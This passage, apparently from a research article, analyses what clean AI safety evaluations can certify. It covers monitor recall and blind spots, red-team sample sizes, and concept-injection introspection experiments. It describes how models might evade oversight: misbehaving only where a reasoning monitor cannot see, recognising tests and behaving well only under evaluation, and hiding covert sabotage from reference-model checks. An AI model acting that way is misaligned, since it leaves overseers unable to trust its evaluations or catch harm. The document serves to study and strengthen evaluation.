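When two models each have no detections in 1,000 runs, the evidence about their true rates can still differ greatly. If the monitor's recall is 50% on the first model and 5% on the second, the 95% upper limits on their true rates are about 0.6% and 6%. At a true rate of 2%, the monitor would almost certainly have detected at least one case in the first model's runs, but would have had a 37% chance of detecting none in the second's. The equal counts therefore don't show that the models are equally safe. The second model isn't necessarily ten times worse either, since both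 true rates could be zero.

Treating upper limits as estimates causes trouble in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism and can make comparisons incoherent. Suppose an evaluator tests for ten kinds of misbehaviour in 1,000 separate runs each, with full recall, and detects none. The upper limit for each kind is 0.3%, and the ten limits add up to 3%. But if the ten true rates added up to 0.3%, the chance of ten clean tests would be only 5%, so the 95% upper limit on the total is 0.3%, a tenth of the summed limits.

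*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar objection to using upper limits as inputs to decisions, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends a prior that represents what the analyst knows, because priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 1,000 runs with no detections and full recall, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of about 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. The difference matters little if both rates are tolerable, but it could change a decision about a catastrophic harm.

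Reports often cover many kinds of misbehaviour and give an upper limit on the rate of each kind that nobody observed. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 20 independent kinds there can be a 64% chance that at least one limit is too low. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues discuss a standard adjustment in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). It replaces the 3 in the rule of three with the natural logarithm of the number of kinds divided by 0.05. For 20 kinds this is about 6, which doubles every limit. The 20 must include the kinds that did appear, because looking at the results and then counting only the unseen kinds makes the limits too low. Colombi and colleagues also derive tighter limits that use how often the other kinds appeared.

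### Misses that repetition cannot fix

The formula for n runs assumes that a miss in one run doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. This assumption fails if the detector can't detect that kind of misbehaviour. For example, a monitor that reads only written reasoning can't catch something a model never writes down, however many transcripts it reads.

Suppose there is a 50% prior chance that a model has a harmful habit that would appear in 1% of its runs. The monitor normally catches half of such runs, but there is a 10% chance that it is blind to this habit. If the habit exists, the chance of no detections is

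0.1 + 0.9 × 0.995ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, but the first stays at 0.1. The next table gives the probability that the habit exists after n clean runs.

| Clean runs | Monitor certainly not blind | 10% chance that the monitor is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 9.1% |

The probability that the model misbehaves can't fall below 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9.1%. After 1,000 clean runs, an evaluator who ignored the possible blind spot would be far too confident that the model doesn't misbehave, and more so with every further clean run. The rule of three also fails. Even if the model misbehaved in every run, there would be a 10% chance of no detections, so a clean record can't rule out any true rate at the 95% level.

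Asking the same judge again does not correct errors that it repeats, which is why all three of Mohammadi's samples missed the same 32 of the 50 invented promises. If the misses had been independent, all three would have been expected to miss only 23 to 28.

Adding a different detector can lower the floor, but only to the extent that its blind spots differ from the first one's. If a second monitor also has a 10% chance of being blind to the habit, independently of the first, both are blind with probability 1%, and the floor falls from 9.1% to about 1%. If the second is blind in half the cases where the first is, the floor falls only to 4.8%. Monitoring the model's actions as well as its reasoning is therefore likely to help more than another thousand readings of the reasoning.

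### Repeated visits to ponds

Ecologists often have to decide whether a species is absent from a site or just wasn't seen. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) write in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* that failing to detect a species doesn't imply absence unless the chance of detecting it is 100%. Their method, now called an occupancy model, uses repeated visits to estimate both how often the species is present and how often observers miss it.

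Suppose observers visit each of 100 ponds five times and have a 30% chance of hearing frogs on each visit to a pond where they live. The chance of missing them on all five visits is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so observers detect frogs at 83% of occupied ponds. If they hear frogs at 50 ponds, about 50 ÷ 0.83, or 60, are occupied. About 10 of the 50 silent ponds are therefore occupied, which gives each silent pond about a 20% chance of having frogs.

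The visits themselves reveal the detection rate. If observers hear a frog on the second and fifth visits to a pond, they know that the other three visits were misses, provided nobody mistook another sound for the frog. A silent pond has two explanations, and the model adds their probabilities:

chance of five silent visits = occupied share × (1 − detection rate)⁵ + unoccupied share.

We can estimate the occupied share and the detection rate together by fitting such expressions to the records from all the ponds. MacKenzie and colleagues applied this method to 32 wetland sites in Maryland. They estimated that American toads occupied 49% of the sites, although observers had found them at only about 34%. For spring peepers, a small tree frog, the estimate was 85%, barely above the observed 83%.

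The simple model assumes that a pond stays occupied or unoccupied throughout the visits and that every occupied pond has the same detection rate. The second assumption often fails because ponds with many frogs are louder than ponds with few. If the rate is 55% at half of the occupied ponds and 5% at the other half, the average is still 30%, but the chance of missing the frogs on all five visits rises from 17% to 40%. Quiet ponds are a partial version of the shared blind spot, and observers can learn little about them from the ponds where they do hear frogs.

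False positives cause the opposite error. Miller and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, noted that occupancy methods had concentrated on missed species and paid less attention to species recorded where they don't live. Even a 2% chance of a false record on each visit would make about 10% of empty ponds look occupied after five visits. More visits give stronger evidence of absence if the species is never recorded, but they also raise the chance of at least one false record at an empty pond.

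Evaluators could use the same design on transcripts by treating each transcript as a pond and each judge's reading of it as a visit. The estimate would have the same weakness if some misbehaviour were hard for every judge to see.

### Certifying freedom from disease

Veterinarians who want to certify that a region is free of a disease face the same problem, because they can test only some of the animals, and the test misses some infections. They start by choosing a design prevalence, the lowest rate of infection that the survey should be able to find. They then calculate the chance that the survey would detect at least one infected animal at that rate:

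survey sensitivity = 1 − (1 − recall × design prevalence)ⁿ.

If 2% of a large population is infected, a survey using a perfect test needs 149 animals to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one infection. A test with 80% recall needs 186 animals, and one with 20% recall needs 748. If there was a 50% chance before the survey that the population was infected at this level, finding no infections in any one of these surveys lowers that chance to about 5%.

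Infectious diseases cluster in herds, so a survey of 186 animals from a few farms could easily miss an outbreak elsewhere. To account for this, a two-stage survey sets one design prevalence for herds and another for animals within an infected herd. Suppose these are 1% and 20%, and vets test 15 animals per herd with 80% recall. The chance of detecting an infected herd is then 1 − 0.84¹⁵, or 93%. A 95% chance of detecting the disease in the region requires testing about 322 herds, or 4,830 animals.

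A more specific test can check any positive result, so that the region doesn't lose its status over a false alarm. Like human reviewers, this second test has its own recall, so the calculation has to multiply the recalls of both tests.

The certificate means that the disease is probably not present at or above the design prevalence. For a contagious disease, that is often close to a claim of absence, because an infection usually spreads through a herd over time. AI misbehaviour does not have to spread. A model might produce a dangerous answer to one request in a million indefinitely, so evaluators can't use biology to justify a design prevalence of 1% or 2% and have to choose one based on how much harm they would tolerate.

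### What a clean red-team result can certify

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the likelihood argument to tests that find none. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate and an acceptable one that is half as high. With perfect independence between prompts, a clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

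[(1 − elevated rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. With an elevated rate of 1%, the multiplier is 0.07, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77, so a clean result is only weak evidence.

Kaur's two theorems turn this into a boundary. Both assume a fixed scoring rule, a maximum affordable number of prompts and approximately independent trials. The boundary is roughly

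lowest certifiable harm rate = −ln(multiplier) ÷ (maximum prompts × 0.5),

where the multiplier is the largest one that counts as informative. Above this rate, some affordable test can provide the required evidence, and below it none can. If 100,000 prompts are affordable and halving the odds is enough, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one harmful output in 72,000. At a 1% harm rate, halving the odds takes 138 prompts and dividing them by ten takes 458. At 0.01%, dividing them by ten takes about 46,000, while the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

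The next table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a given harm rate nevertheless produces a clean result.

| Harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | about 0 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | about 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

The required sample sizes are large partly because of which hypotheses are being compared. Distinguishing a harm rate from half that rate takes about twice as many clean prompts as distinguishing it from zero. But even the comparison with zero requires a sample of the same order of magnitude, and current test suites are still too small for rare harms.

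These calculations use the harm rate that the scorer would record. A scorer with 20% recall records a true rate of 1% as 0.2%, so dividing the odds by ten takes about 2,300 prompts instead of 458. Kaur says that only detection sensitivity can move a harm across the boundary, and suggests that a stricter judge could do this by flagging borderline answers. That helps only if the unsafe model gives more borderline answers. If both models give them equally often, the recorded rate rises but the models are no easier to tell apart.

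Kaur also claims that, above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For 520 prompts, that rate is 0.13%. At a harm rate of 1%, Kaur calculates that the clean result is stronger by a factor of 1.4. But a model with that rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing just one is also evidence for the lower rate. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the harm rate is below about 0.27%.

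A trial by a skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than a prompt in a passive test. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A passive test at a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure in the first case. Kaur stresses that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, and that counting it as a hundred would greatly overstate the evidence.

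Ordinary test prompts are not fully independent either, since many are variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, Kaur's approximate correction divides the sample size by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the rule-of-three limit would rise from 0.6% to about 2%.

Test prompts also may not resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from ordinary users and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Ordinary queries seldom include attacks, so this doesn't show that the tests differ from real attacks. But without some reason to connect the test prompts with real use, finding no harm in a test doesn't limit how much harm there could be in real use.

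### Milestones and repeated attempts

Some tests divide a long task into milestones because agents rarely complete the whole task. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a four-milestone task, starting each model ten times from a prepared state at each milestone. Each model failed all 40 of its runs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues asked what such a record implies about an agent that keeps trying after it fails.

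The number of attempts an agent can make with at most a 1% risk of completing the task depends on whether it loses its progress after a failure. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success probability of up to about 8.8% at each milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which at that rate has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about one in 17,000. The risk then stays at or below 1% for 169 attempts at single milestones, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, the limit is only 10 attempts.

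Low recall would matter a lot here because its effect multiplies across milestones. If the scorer recognised only half of the successes at each milestone, perhaps because agents reached some by an unexpected route, the probability compatible with the record would double at each one. The probability of four successes in a row would rise sixteenfold, and the record would cover 10 complete tries from the start instead of 166.

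The certificate also requires that the agent's chance of success in use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it. The assumption can fail if the agent learns between attempts or if one hidden factor affects them all. Suppose an agent succeeds at everything on 10% of days and at nothing on the rest. A test on randomly chosen days would record a 10% success rate at each of two milestones. That suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 10% if both attempts fall on the same day.

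### If the model recognises the test

Recognition of a test can act as such a hidden factor. In the mildest case, a model recognises some prompts at random and always behaves well when it does, which has the same effect as lower recall. Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, identified 45.5% of single test interactions as tests. If a model recognised that share of prompts, the upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour after 1,000 clean runs would rise from 0.3% to 0.55%. This estimate is optimistic, because the requests most likely to provoke misbehaviour may also look most like tests. A model that recognised exactly those requests would produce a clean record whatever its true rate.

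A model might also detect early that it is being tested and behave well throughout. Its answers would all depend on that one decision, so extra prompts would add almost no evidence. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of doing this, a clean record can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of ten, as with a blind monitor.

The problem is easier to see in very large tests. By Kaur's formula, 100,000 prompts with no detected harm divide the odds of a 0.1% harm rate, compared with an acceptable rate of 0.05%, by more than 10²¹. But a model with the acceptable rate would be expected to produce about 50 harmful outputs in that test. Detecting none would be nearly impossible at either rate, so it would suggest a much lower harm rate, a broken scorer or a model that had recognised the test.

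Kaur's negative theorem is more robust to these failures than the positive one. Correlated prompts and good behaviour under test both make an unsafe model more likely to produce clean results, so a harm that was too rare to certify as absent is still too rare. The guarantee that 458 clean prompts divide the odds by ten no longer holds, because it requires independence, which can fail when a model recognises that it is being tested.

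Experiments that edited models' reasoning suggest that awareness may affect covert actions more than refusals. A clean record on covert sabotage therefore deserves more suspicion than a clean record on ordinary harmful requests.

Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same test on a model known to have the harmful capability and recording how often it succeeds. This measures the recall of the whole test, including the prompts and the scorer, but overestimates it if the target hides its behaviour and the reference model doesn't. Suppose the test succeeds against 90% of reference models and 10% of acceptable ones, but an unsafe target would hide successfully half the time. The real success rate against unsafe targets is then 45%, and a failed test divides the odds that the target is unsafe by 1.6 instead of nine. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models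 but almost never publish the success rate, so outsiders can't do this calculation even if they ignore hiding.

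## What a low detection rate shows about a capability

In some experiments the system under test is itself the detector. A researcher asks an AI model whether it recognises a test, or whether someone has altered its internal processing, and counts how often it answers correctly. The model's hit rate depends on how readily it says yes as well as on how well it can tell the cases apart, so a hit rate of 20% does not by itself show that the model mostly lacks the ability.

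### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory separates these two influences. It assumes that each case gives the observer some internal evidence, which varies but is higher on average when the signal is present. The observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. A yes is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is absent, so the hit rate is recall and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate.

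In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not the signal is present. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An observer who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so d′ is 0. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

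Suppose model A notices 20% of signals and has 1% false alarms, while model B notices 60% and has 30% false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 20% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 30% |
| Youden's J | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| d′ | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| Hit rate if false alarms were 1% | 20% | 6% |
| Hit rate if false alarms were 30% | 83% | 60% |

Model B has three times as many hits as A, but A is much better at telling the cases apart. At the same false-alarm rate, A would have more hits than B. B also has a higher Youden's J, because J measures each model at its current threshold. That makes J the right measure for someone who has to use the answers without adjusting the threshold. With the best threshold for each model, A's J would be 0.54 and B's would still be 0.30.

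### Injecting a concept into a model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice changes to their own internal activity. While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was asked to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result was a pattern that represents the concept.

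Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To count as a success, the answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words.

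Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made its text incoherent. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but then remarked that the ocean was calm.

Unlike an ordinary hit rate, the 20% counts only trials in which the model both noticed an injection and named the right concept, so the rate of noticing may be higher. But it comes from the best layer and strength that Lindsey found, so performance at a typical setting is lower.

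d′ is infinite if the false-alarm rate is exactly zero, but zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 3% false alarms and 20% hits, d′ would be about 1.0, still well above chance.

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes in 42% of 50 injection trials, but it also said yes 20% of the time without an injection, which gives a d′ of just 0.6. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. The vaguer question produced more yeses but much weaker evidence of an ability.

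Hit rates can also mislead when comparing models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The base version, before the training that turns it into an assistant, reported a thought in about 40% of injection trials, and the finished assistant did so in about 38%. But the base version also reported a thought in 42% of control trials, while the assistant never did. The base version could not tell the two kinds of trial apart, despite its slightly higher hit rate.

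### What the average hides

Macar and colleagues ran 100 injection trials for each of 500 concepts on the finished Gemma model. The mean detection rate was 38% and the median was 30%. The model never detected 63 of the concepts and detected 55 at least 90% of the time.

A mean detection rate of 38% could describe two different models. One might detect each concept in 38% of trials, while the other always detects 38% of concepts and never detects the rest. With ten independent attempts at a random concept, the first model would detect it at least once 99% of the time, and the second 38% of the time.

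The average also depends on which words the researcher chooses. Gemma did best with concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, although it never detected silk or pillows. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A list of mostly abstract words would probably favour Opus, and a list of foods and animals might favour Gemma. Comparing the two models requires using the same list for both, and preferably reporting results separately for each kind of concept.

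False-alarm rates can also vary with the prompt. Macar and colleagues found no false alarms when they numbered their trials from 1 to 10 in the prompt, but when they tried other numbers, "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect a thought about apples. The rate of zero therefore applies to the prompts in their main experiment, and a small change in wording could raise it.

### Does injection just make the model say yes?

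The control trials measure how often a model answers yes when no concept is injected. Injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, and the experiment would count those answers as hits. To test this, researchers can inject a concept and ask a question whose correct answer is no.

Lindsey did this with unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text, similarly found that injection never changed a correct no into a yes on 100 factual questions. The tested model reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one.

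However, injection may fail to change an answer the model is certain of, even when it would change a less certain one. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. Injection changed the probability of a yes by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the question about injection was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the confusing questions shifted more than that question did.

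Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that more closely resembled the real one. They injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without injection, neither model gave a false alarm, in only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. They then asked Qwen, during injection, whether a different model had received an injected thought. At many layers, the rate of "yes" answers was about the same as when the question was about Qwen itself, which suggests that injection was biasing Qwen's answers to this kind of prompt.

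At other layers, Qwen said yes to the real question about itself more often than to any of the control questions, so Lederman and Mahowald concluded that some of the effect was genuine. But at one setting in those layers, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A false-alarm rate of zero without injection therefore greatly overstates how well the model discriminates.

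Macar and colleagues tested the objection by looking at how injection affects Gemma's internal activity. If the model detected a concept only because its pattern pushed in a "yes" direction, reversing the pattern should push towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23% of pairs, both directions led the model to report a thought, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

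Some of Gemma's internal features (recurring patterns of activity) normally promote the answer "no" and become weaker during injection. Restoring these features to their usual level reduced detection from about 40% to 10%. Removing the features that most directly promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference. This is good evidence that injection doesn't simply push Gemma towards "yes", though it could in other models.

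A forced choice avoids the problem, because the model can't succeed just by saying yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes prompts that ask a model which of two sentences contains an injected thought, or which contains the stronger one. The researchers begin the model's answer with a statement that it has detected a thought, so it only has to choose the sentence. According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found that injection shifted one model's answers to unrelated questions about as much as its answers to the question about detecting an injected thought. But Godet also found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers.

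### Noticing something without knowing what

A model could notice that something is wrong without recognising the injected concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen often reported an injection but named the wrong concept, and 75% of those wrong guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

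Two further experiments separated detection from identification. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. When they put the concept's name into the model's earlier reply as a hint, identification improved more than detection at every layer. They suggest that the model first detects an anomaly and then guesses its content, and that continued injection makes the right word more likely to come up.

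Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts while Qwen processed the start of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model to choose the concept from a list. When they read the choice from a late layer, under the best prompt, the model favoured "programming" nearly every time it was injected and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injection can make a word more likely without the model having recognised the injection as such.

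This dispute affects how to interpret the 20% for Opus 4.1, because that figure counts only trials in which the model both detected and identified the injection. If detection and identification use separate mechanisms, a low rate could mean that the model seldom notices injections or that it notices them but can't name them. Macar and colleagues also found that the two depended on largely different parts of Gemma, so a report should give a separate rate for each.

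Even detection may not be specific to injections. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an experiment with only normal and injection trials can't distinguish "my activations were altered" from "something is unusual". They added a third condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models frequently called these trials injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

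A model's d′ therefore depends on which cases count as the absence of a signal. The models might have a high d′ when injections are compared with ordinary text and a much lower one when they are compared with unusual text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the experiments show a general ability to detect anomalies but provide no evidence that models monitor their own internal states. Lederman and Mahowald agree with them on much of what the models can do, but accept a weaker standard for introspection, under which detecting an internal anomaly is enough.

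### Comparing models without a threshold

If an observer gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure how well the score separates positive cases from negative ones without choosing a threshold. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same AUC that Donnelly and colleagues used to judge their probes. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

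In the simplest signal detection model, AUROC and d′ contain the same information. A d′ of 1.48 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85, and a d′ of 0.78 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71.

Graded scores can show an ability that yes-or-no answers miss. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked models whether their computation had changed and how confident they were. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, whether or not there had been an intervention, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But it was less confident after an intervention, and its confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647.

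*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) uses AUROC to compare how well 37 open-weight models recognise tests. The models read 500 conversations and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The next table compares some of these results with earlier results for people and two proprietary models. The accuracy figures treat a score above 0.5 as a judgement of "evaluation".

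| | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.819 | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.789 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.760 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.714 | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.693 | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.675 | 66.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more accurate than people at recognising tests but has a lower AUROC. Gemma 2 27B is about 5 points less accurate than Qwen3-8B but has a higher AUROC. Gemma probably orders the conversations at least as well as Qwen3-8B does, and loses accuracy because 0.5 is a poor threshold for its scores. These differences are small, and Nayan and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact order of the best models, but they find that 24 of the 37 models perform better than chance.

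AUROC removes the effect of the threshold, but it doesn't show whether a model is using the right clues. Many test prompts look like benchmark questions, so a model might distinguish them from real requests by format alone. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a second set of prompts in which both tests and real requests came in benchmark and casual formats. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, so both models had apparently been relying mostly on format.

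The highest AUROC on this second set was 0.622, for the small Gemma 3 1B, although its accuracy was only 42%. The set contained unequal numbers of tests and real requests, so a model could gain or lose accuracy just by giving one answer more often.

A moderate AUROC may also be of little use when false alarms have to be rare. Under the equal-spread model, Qwen3-14B's AUROC of 0.714 corresponds to a d′ of 0.8. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Qwen3-14B would recognise about 6% of tests, and an observer with the human AUROC would recognise about 15%.

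### Possible, reliable or absent

The claims that a model can do something, that it does it reliably, and that it did not do it in a particular case need different evidence. One verified success shows that a model can do something. A single yes usually isn't enough, because a model with a 1% false-alarm rate would say yes about once in 100 trials with nothing to detect. Naming the injected concept is better evidence, since there are thousands of possible words, but it is still weak evidence if the model tends to guess that word anyway, as Qwen does with "apple".

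It takes far more evidence to show that a model is reliable. A researcher would need 59 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 95% of the time.

A low success rate may still be enough if the model can keep trying. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

If a task instead requires 50 successes in a row, even a model with a 95% success rate at each step would complete it only 8% of the time. A 5% success rate could therefore be alarming for a harmful act that needs to succeed only once, but useless for a long task in which every step must succeed.

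The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a success. If the model always succeeds on 5% of tasks and always fails on the rest, 50 attempts at a random task still give a 5% chance of success. Gemma's results on injected concepts fall between these two cases. For a concept with the median detection rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one detection. For each of the 63 concepts it missed in all 100 attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3%, so ten attempts would probably produce no detections.

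Failures on a test are evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that the test would have produced successes if the model had it. Fifty failures with one prompt suggest a success rate below about 6% with that prompt. They don't rule out a higher rate with a better prompt, added tools or further training.

### Drawing the ability out

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much the prompt matters. When they asked Qwen directly whether someone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, its average probability of saying yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probabilities rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

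A lower threshold alone can't easily explain this. If we treat these average probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2. At the original d′, allowing 0.8% false alarms would have raised the hit rate only to about 1%. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injections.

The best prompt was hard to predict. Across 24 combinations of question and background text, balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers) ranged from 50.1% to 84%. The highest score came from a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 75.2% to 37.9% accuracy when given the document that helped Qwen. The same prompt may bring out the ability in one model and suppress it in another, so using it for every model is not necessarily fair.

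Changing the model can reveal more than changing the prompt. Macar and colleagues suspected that Gemma denied having injected thoughts partly because training had taught it to deny having any thoughts. When they suppressed the internal pattern associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The increase in detection may mostly reflect a lower threshold for reporting a thought. The new rates give a d′ of 1.8, about the same as the original d′ if the true false-alarm rate was originally 0.1%. In that case, the model could already distinguish trials with injected thoughts from those without, but nearly always answered no.

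Macar and colleagues also trained a small, constant addition to Gemma's activations, using examples of correct answers for 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They think the addition brought out an ability the model already had, because it mainly seemed to strengthen existing internal processes.

However, training can also teach a model a new ability, which is why Singh and colleagues avoided fine-tuned models. Whether training revealed the ability or created it matters less for finding out what a user could get the model to do with modest effort than for deciding whether the released model already monitors its own activity.

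Ferrara's study shows how informative a careful negative result can be. Eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters answered questions about changes to their computation. Across 11,216 pairs of trials with and without a change, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 test trials correctly, which shows that the experiment could detect the ability when a model had it.

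The fine-tuned model had learned to answer this kind of question, so its success doesn't show that the question would reveal the ability in a model without that training. Simple classifiers could detect the changes from the activations of two of the models that weren't fine-tuned, with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was present inside these models even though their answers didn't reveal it. A different prompt might have revealed it, as one did for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, or the models might have had no way to use the information in an answer.
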